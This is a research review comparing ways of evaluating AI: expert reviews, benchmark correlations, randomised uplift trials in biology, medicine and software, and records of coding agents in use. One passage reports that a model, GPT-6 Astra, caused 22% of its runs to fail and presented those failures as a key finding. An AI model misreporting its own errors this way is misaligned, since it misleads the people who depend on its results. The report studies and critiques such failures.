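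The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of .90, but it overstated the share of acceptable work two- to threefold on the newest models. The correlation alone would have suggested that the judge could replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety still uses human evaluators.

Partial credit also makes a large difference. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that they and their colleagues do at work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, an error that a few good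 charts elsewhere in the report would not make up for.

However, Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. This left only tasks that AI still fails, so the lack of any acceptable results overstates how far AI is from doing the staff's work.

### From a finished file to a workplace

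Expert reviewers can judge a file, but most of what makes it useful to an employer happens before or after the review. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

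Reviewers in a study also don't face the consequences of their decisions. METR's maintainers accepted or rejected changes to a private copy of old code, and none of them would have to repair it later. Merge decisions in live projects do have consequences, but maintainers there usually know who wrote the code. METR also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more code, in which case the same change could get a different verdict in two years.

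A review can also make AI look less useful than it is. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is nearly right, and a maintainer who rejects a change over its style might need only five minutes to fix it. Whether AI saves time overall depends on how long people spend briefing it and checking and correcting its work. METR's earlier trial with open-source developers measured working time directly, and the developers took longer when they used AI.

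## Statistical comparisons across many AI models

Expert reviews are slow, so they usually cover only a handful of models. A benchmark that a computer can score is easy to rerun, and public leaderboards hold results for hundreds of models. Researchers can therefore study AI models much as psychologists study people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test item, and use correlations across models to see which benchmarks measure the same thing. Some also check whether a model's scores predict how it does on tasks outside the benchmarks.

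### One general factor, and how much of it is age

Factor analysis finds a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others. A single general factor can account for most of that correlation.

AI benchmarks overlap in the same way. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was .79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for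 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance.

This factor could reflect general intelligence, but several separate abilities would produce the same pattern if they all improved together as developers built larger models and trained them on better data. Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor (R² = .505), so much of the order on a leaderboard reflects which models are newer. Zhu then removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but it was still by far the largest factor. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 points.

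### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something separate?

Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic, because they imitate paid work or have the AI use software tools over many steps. One is GDPval, whose tasks come from experienced professionals. The other eight test skills such as answering science questions, scientific coding and following instructions. Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something a general score misses, and the results seem to conflict.

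Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variance than the matching factor does in 95% of random datasets of the same size. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The first factor explained 9.53 units, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second explained 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor therefore met the rule, both before and after Zhu removed the time trend, so this test found no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

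In the second test, Zhu predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, testing only on models that were not used to fit the prediction. A plain average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error from .47 to .43 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear gain.

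Both results can hold because a second dimension can improve a prediction even when it is too small to pass the first test. The first test is also harder to pass when one dimension dominates. No dimension dominates in random data, so the second can easily explain 1.5 units. In Zhu's data the first dimension explained 9.53 units, which left only 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of .22 each. The second explained four times that average. Another common criterion would have kept four dimensions.

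Three factors also beat the plain average on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The gain also depends on the prediction method. The plain average did better with two decision-tree methods, though both methods were less accurate to begin with.

The twelve benchmarks thus measure more than one thing, but there is little sign of a distinct capability for paid work. GDPval was especially easy to predict, with the other eleven scores explaining 88% of its variance. A company that knows those eleven scores would learn little more about a model's relative standing from GDPval, at least among models as varied as these. However, the eleven include the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not try to predict all four from the eight non-economic ones alone.

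### Why benchmarks agree less among the strongest models

Benchmarks agreed less among the strongest models in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*. Jason Wang measured this by the effective number of dimensions, or how many independent measures a set of benchmarks is worth. For k benchmarks, Wang's formula is equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1)m),

where m is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. The result is k if the benchmarks are all uncorrelated and 1 if they all correlate perfectly. For twelve benchmarks, the number rose from 2.1 across all 295 models to 4.8 among the half with the highest average scores, which means that the typical correlation between two benchmarks fell from about .65 to .37.

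Strong models might really be more specialised, for example because one developer concentrates on coding and another on science. Or they might only look more specialised because choosing models by their average score shrinks the differences in their general ability, an effect called range restriction.

To estimate the effect of restriction alone, suppose that all twelve benchmarks correlate .65 with one another and that scores follow a normal distribution. Keeping only the half of the models with the highest averages removes 64% of the variance in those averages. The correlation between any two benchmarks then falls from .65 to .39, and the effective number of dimensions rises from 2.1 to 4.5. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for the three leaderboard datasets for which Wang compared the full sample with the strongest half.

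| Benchmarks | Models | Dimensions, all models | Dimensions, strongest half | Expected from restriction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, both versions (12) | 295 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 (6) | 458 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| LiveBench (7) | 37 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Restriction is enough to explain the rise in the first case, and more than enough in the other two. The calculation is rough because real benchmarks don't all correlate equally and their scores are often skewed. But these data give no reason to think strong models are more specialised than weak ones.

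Among the stronger half of the 295 models, the second dimension separated reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks, which looks like a real difference between models. Such differences probably exist in the full sample too, where much larger differences in general ability hide them.

Results from a more varied collection of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI don't fit this account, which predicts that the effective number of dimensions should rise when the comparison is restricted to the strongest models. Instead, it fell from 7.1 across 49 models to 5.7 among the strongest. The stronger group has fewer models than there are benchmarks, so many correlations arise by chance and lower the count, but this may not explain the whole drop.

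A comparison of two benchmarks in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) shows more direct signs of specialisation. It covers SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from METR's study of maintainers, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten developers, scores on the two had a correlation of .72. Google's models scored an average of 5.5 points higher on the science questions than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Most of the scores came from the developers.

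Amin also predicted each developer's science scores from the pattern among the other developers' models. For the four developers with at least three models, the average error was 9.2 points. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. A buyer could not have used those five coding scores to tell which model was best at science, even though the correlation across all 34 models was high.

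The choice of benchmarks largely determines which strong model comes first. Wang randomly split the twelve benchmarks in half 500 times, and in 92% of the splits, a different model came first in each half.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict performance on tasks that should require common sense. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then gave the same models eight other tasks, including predicting what someone with a false belief will do, recognising sarcasm, and judging whether a series of physical events is plausible.

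To simulate encountering an unfamiliar model, they fitted a prediction to five model families and applied it to the sixth, repeating this for each family. They first used only a model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics, logic and science, and then added the commonsense scores. Adding these helped most on the tasks about false beliefs and physical events, where the best predictions explained 48% and 45% of the variance in accuracy, compared with almost none without those scores. For sarcasm, and for a task about speakers' emotions, every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

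The commonsense benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. On average, a model's rank on a task was six places away from its rank on a benchmark. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average.

The benchmarks also did not reliably predict best in their own area. Those about social situations, for example, predicted social tasks better than they predicted other tasks, but the other commonsense benchmarks predicted social tasks at least as well. Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of all four benchmarks, whose makers had removed or reworded questions to address known faults. None predicted consistently better than its original, so better questions can improve the content evidence for a benchmark without improving its predictions. Scores on the original WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a pronoun refers to, correlated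 .88 with scores on the false-belief task, but scores on a paraphrased version correlated only .35.

When Gevers and Daelemans held model size, family and the other test scores constant, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. Some of the tasks were also too short to be reliable checks on the benchmarks. The task about speakers' emotions had 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 percentage points. All eight tasks were multiple-choice tests. The models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are well behind those of late 2026.

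*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) instead predicts success on individual questions from what each question demands. It defines 18 scales for these demands. Most cover abilities such as logical reasoning or fields of knowledge such as natural science, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. Level 0 means the question makes no such demand. Roughly one person in ten should be able to meet a level 2 demand, and one in 10,000 a level 5 demand.

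GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with that consensus (.86 on an index where anything above .70 counts as good).

The ratings help to explain why benchmarks that are all supposed to test mathematical reasoning can give very different scores. One DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. Zhou and colleagues estimated that this model succeeds half the time at level 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and level 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question is rated 2 and 1 on these scales, while the hard OlymMATH questions are rated around 4 and sometimes 5.

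For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings, including one for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of .50 is no better than chance. The average was .84 for new questions from familiar tasks, .81 for tasks the program had never seen, and .75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model they had trained to predict success from the text of the questions also reached .84 on familiar tasks, but only .79 on new ones.

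The estimated chances were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. This makes the method useful for predicting how often a particular model will succeed, which a correlation across models can't show. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure how well the method chooses between models.

Their questions are also much more clear-cut than most work. They included only tasks with an objectively right answer and left out those that call for long texts or have several valid answers. They later dropped about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. A consultant's report would not have met any of these conditions. Even though the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, there were too few very hard questions to find the limits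 of the best models.

### What counts as a population of models

AI models have no natural population like an employer's applicants, so the results of these studies depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. They also depend on what the researcher counts as one model. When Zhu kept only the best setting of each model, the sample shrank only from 96 to 89, but the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

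Zhu and Wang both call their models "frontier", yet by Wang's formula Zhu's twelve benchmarks amount to only about 1.6 dimensions, compared with 4.8 for Wang's. The two studies used different benchmarks and different models. Wang kept only models with high average scores, whereas Zhu's models varied enough that release date explained half of the leading factor. Neither number is a fixed property of AI models in general.

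Zhou and colleagues object to factor analysis on these grounds. They cite two studies from around the same time that applied it to language models and found different factors. Their own method estimates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so the estimates don't change when other models join the sample. The scales still depend on a human population, because the levels refer to the share of people who could meet a demand. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by rule of thumb, without testing a sample of people.

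Another problem is that many models share an ancestor. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen compared five variants of one small Qwen model. The variants mostly got the same questions right and wrong, with a typical correlation of .89. If a family is better at coding than at science, every variant repeats that pattern, and counting the variants as independent models makes a study's results look more certain than they are. Gevers and Daelemans' sample is closer to six cases than to 23 for predicting how a new developer's model will behave.

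Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models in the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even though the leaderboard's six benchmarks had 28,659 questions in total. Adjacent models in a ranking of nearly 400 are bound to have close scores, but ranking one place higher is still not a good reason to pay more for a model.

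Developers also watch the same leaderboards and can train their models with popular benchmarks in mind. If some do this more than others, their models will score higher on many benchmarks at once, and part of the general factor will reflect test preparation.

Rankings by public vote are a partial check. Wang compared them with rankings from ordinary benchmarks and AI judges, and found an average rank correlation of .75 in comparisons of 10 to 31 models. The general factor therefore extends to what people prefer in a chat. But Arena voters compare two answers without having to rely on either of them at work.

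None of these studies tested its predictions against performance in actual use. Zhu predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, while Gevers and Daelemans, like Zhou and colleagues, predicted answers to test questions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to bring the method closer to real jobs. They adapted Zhou and colleagues' rating method to profile six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work.

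The employees rated only importance because rating the difficulty of every task in a job would have taken them too long. An accountant might report that working memory matters a great deal, but that doesn't show how much of it a particular audit requires or whether an AI has enough. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the resulting scores to choose which tasks to try out with AI, much as an employer can use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants who must still pass a probationary period.

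## Randomised trials of people using AI

Expert reviewers assess what an AI produces, but not how much it helps the person using it. Researchers can measure that directly in a randomised trial. They give some people an AI and others none, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. They call any improvement uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why access to the AI should be assigned at random. Workers who choose to use AI may be more motivated than those who don't, and would have done better anyway. Random assignment spreads motivation, and everything else about the participants, roughly evenly between the groups. If the results then differ by more than chance could explain, access to the AI caused the difference.

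### Two biology studies with opposite results

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In February 2026, two research teams reported on whether models from about the same generation helped people with little biology training.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Some problems were multiple-choice, and others required programming or long written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory, on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices had a goal for each task but no instructions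 for reaching it. In both studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 47 people at random; 10 alternated between AI and no AI | All 153 at random |
| AI models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | The same three companies' models, with GPT-5 added in August 2025 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
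| Outcome | Correct answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Success with AI | About 17% | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the remaining set, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the AI group scored slightly lower (.53 against .58). Much of the AI's value on the other seven may therefore have come from finding the right information.

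This study was only partly a randomised trial. The ten people who alternated between conditions answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, so those results depend heavily on them. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take at least 90.

The laboratory trial was stricter. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The AI models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

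### Why the results differ

The two teams measured different things. The computer-based study measured benchmark scores, and the AI could often supply the answer. About 80% of the participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions. The study shows that novices can extract a good part of a model's knowledge, but it does not show that they could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

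Chance could also have affected the result, because only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. The interval for the risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, runs from about 0.25 to more than 2.5, where 1 means no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Biologists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, had expected 12% and 27%. With a success rate as low as 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

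Even so, the trial is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the computer-based study. With an odds ratio of 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, giving about 17 successes in the AI group instead of four. An effect that large is outside the trial's interval.

The AI group also made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but a modest benefit fits the data better than none.

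A lack of hands-on skill doesn't seem to fully explain the poor result. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests they needed demonstrations that a chatbot couldn't give. But more novices than the researchers had expected succeeded at cell culture, which depends on manual technique. The AI group had more trouble with a task that required choosing the right materials. Its members submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

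Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND later reread the participants' conversations with the AI. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models are more accurate. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues from SecureBio scientists' own laboratory experience that inexperience is weak protection against misuse. Together, these papers make it risky to assume that novices would do as badly with a current model. They don't show how much better novices would do, because people can misunderstand or ignore correct advice. Nobody seems to have run a second laboratory trial on this scale with newer models.

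Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain why the studies disagree, but it does limit what either study shows about AI in late 2026.

Users' lack of practice with AI is a more plausible part of the explanation. In the computer-based study, the best model working alone usually outscored the novices who had AI, with .49 to their .25 on one set of molecular biology questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the AI find a fault. However, all participants had received four hours of training in using AI, and those who used it more did not do significantly better at cell culture. That result doesn't rule out a benefit from skilled use, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

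### Medical advice: models alone and with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from Oxford, in which researchers could see at what point good advice was lost. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem described in a short text. Participants chose one of five kinds of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

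When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing care than the fourth group, which worked without the AI, and that group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

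Some of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full text. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people supplied more later.

An even larger loss came afterwards, when participants gave their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, only about a third of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 and were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The scoring added to this loss because an answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants would therefore have scored better by copying every suggestion than by trying to choose the best one.

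*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first problem the preformulation gap. Medical benchmarks leave out a large part of diagnosis because someone has already turned the patient's complaint into a clear written case. Doctors do that work themselves when they take a patient's history. In one older study, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

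Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on each scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

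Using an AI to play the patient worked little better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results were only weakly related to how well real people chose care, and unrelated to how well real people named conditions. The simulated results also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the choices of care in ten attempts were either all correct or all incorrect.

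These checks compared only ten scenarios, and some topics had as few as six exam questions. They show that neither kind of test reveals how much performance drops when real people are involved. Determining whether models with higher exam scores help people more would take far more than the three models tested, which date from 2024.

Other users have gained a great deal from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. The students with AI chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On one case, 85% of the AI group were right and nobody in the other group was. The students may have known better what to tell the model, or the cases may have been hard enough without help to leave more room for improvement.

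*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may likewise gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. But training doesn't guarantee a gain. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI barely improved doctors' diagnoses, and doctors using it did worse than the AI alone.

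### Experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial with software developers, which had a poor result despite the developers' expertise. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

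The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts predicted a cut of nearly 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the effect of the AI.

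Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had undocumented knowledge of them that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. These reasons may not apply to a small new project or to someone who doesn't know the code.

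The measured effect of AI also depended on the choice of outcome. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when AI was allowed. A trial that counted lines of code, as some earlier studies had, could have shown a large productivity gain from the same work. Becker and colleagues measured how long each developer took to finish a task the developer had defined in advance, which is much harder to inflate.

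The estimated 19% slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result would not meet the stricter threshold for statistical significance that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The trial is good evidence against the large time savings that everyone expected, but weaker evidence that AI slowed the developers down.

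In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks developers probably did gain more from AI than a year earlier, but considers the estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

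A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

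Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold 40% of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only about 19%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomised.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, and the benefit of AI too small. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record. METR believes its estimates are probably too low overall.

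An outside analyst tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers had lowered the measured speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and adjusts it to 20%. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but the gap gives a sense of how much the missing data could matter.

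### What randomisation can't settle

A well-run trial can show that access to AI changed these participants' results on these tasks, but not that another group would see the same effect. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, explains in the post for METR that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. The same model could produce little uplift among novices this year and more next year, once they have practised or someone has built better tools around it.

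The comparison group also changes as AI spreads. People who don't use AI become less typical, and it gets harder to keep participants from using it. The laboratory trial blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally. This was too little use to affect the conclusions, but a trial in an ordinary office could not control access as tightly.

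Trials are also slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published it in February 2026. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and Righetti puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. But researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, while a trial needs new participants. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

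Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies apply to every model released between trials. The trials would supply the outcome data that most benchmarks lack, but only if researchers assigned participants to particular models. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between models, so that trial produced a single result for all of them. Two trials a year with three models each would take about four years to cover 25 models. A sample of 25 would still give only a rough estimate of the correlation between benchmark scores and uplift, and most of the models would be out of date by then.

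## Records of AI systems in use

Trials are slow and small, but AI systems in use leave records of millions of ordinary tasks. These records show which code a project merged, how long an agent worked before it stopped, and how many miles a driverless car covered between crashes. Unlike benchmarks and expert reviews, they come from work with real consequences. But nobody assigned the work at random, and most of the people who kept the records weren't trying to check whether a test was accurate.

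### AI-written code in live projects

On GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer merges or closes. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that AI coding agents made in 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates for the 33,596 pull requests submitted to the more popular projects.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
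| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex's lead in this table doesn't seem to come from getting easier work. Easier work could put an agent on top, since across all five agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. But *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked only at bug fixes and found much the same gap, with 81.6% merged for Codex and about 42% to 43% for Copilot and Devin.

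Differences in review may explain more of it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median Codex pull request got a decision in under an hour, compared with nine hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Some of the quick merges may have come from the same person who asked for the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Product design could matter too. If users see the finished code before they open a pull request, they can discard failures privately, whereas an agent that opens one as soon as it starts work leaves its failures on the record.

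*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed pull requests that had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Among these, Copilot's merge rate was 68.0% and Devin's was 61.6%, whereas Devin's rate is higher in the table. Copilot had more pull requests still open, which the table counts as not merged.

Even a single agent's merge rate depends heavily on the sample. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. That is 25 percentage points above the figure for Claude Code in the table, a larger difference than the one between Claude Code and Codex.

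The AIDev data can't show whether the agents rank in the same order as on coding benchmarks, because the records name the product and not the model inside it. A change labelled "Cursor" may be the work of a Claude model, as it often was in METR's first trial. Five agents are also too few for the comparison. Anything short of an exact match between the two rankings would fail the usual two-sided test of statistical significance, and unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 120.

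A merge is also an imperfect sign that the code was good. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, only 54.9% of the merged pull requests (46% of all those submitted) went in without further changes. People had revised the rest, but the merge rate counts them as full successes for the agent. It also misses problems that appear later. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

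Rejections can also be a misleading measure of an agent's capability. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others were rejected because of constraints in the project's workflow, and about a third had no visible reason for rejection.

Comparing agents with people on the same projects removes some of these problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two such comparisons. In popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Pull requests that people made with Claude Code also fared worse than those they had written for the same projects without it. These results agree with METR's study of maintainers, but both comparisons concern agents that are now at least a year old.

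### How long agents work unaided

METR also measures how long a task an AI can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found much shorter periods of work in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

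Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five-hour figure is the time a person would need for the task, and the AI may need only a fraction of that. A user can also split a long task into many turns. METR's tests allow no human help and have no real consequences, while in actual use Claude stops to ask questions and users step in.

Users also have good reason not to hand over five-hour tasks if half of them will fail. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for each minute of task length. A model that succeeds on half of five-hour tasks would then succeed on 90% of tasks that take a person 46 minutes, and on 99% of those that take about four minutes. Someone who wants dependable work would choose tasks far shorter than METR's headline figure.

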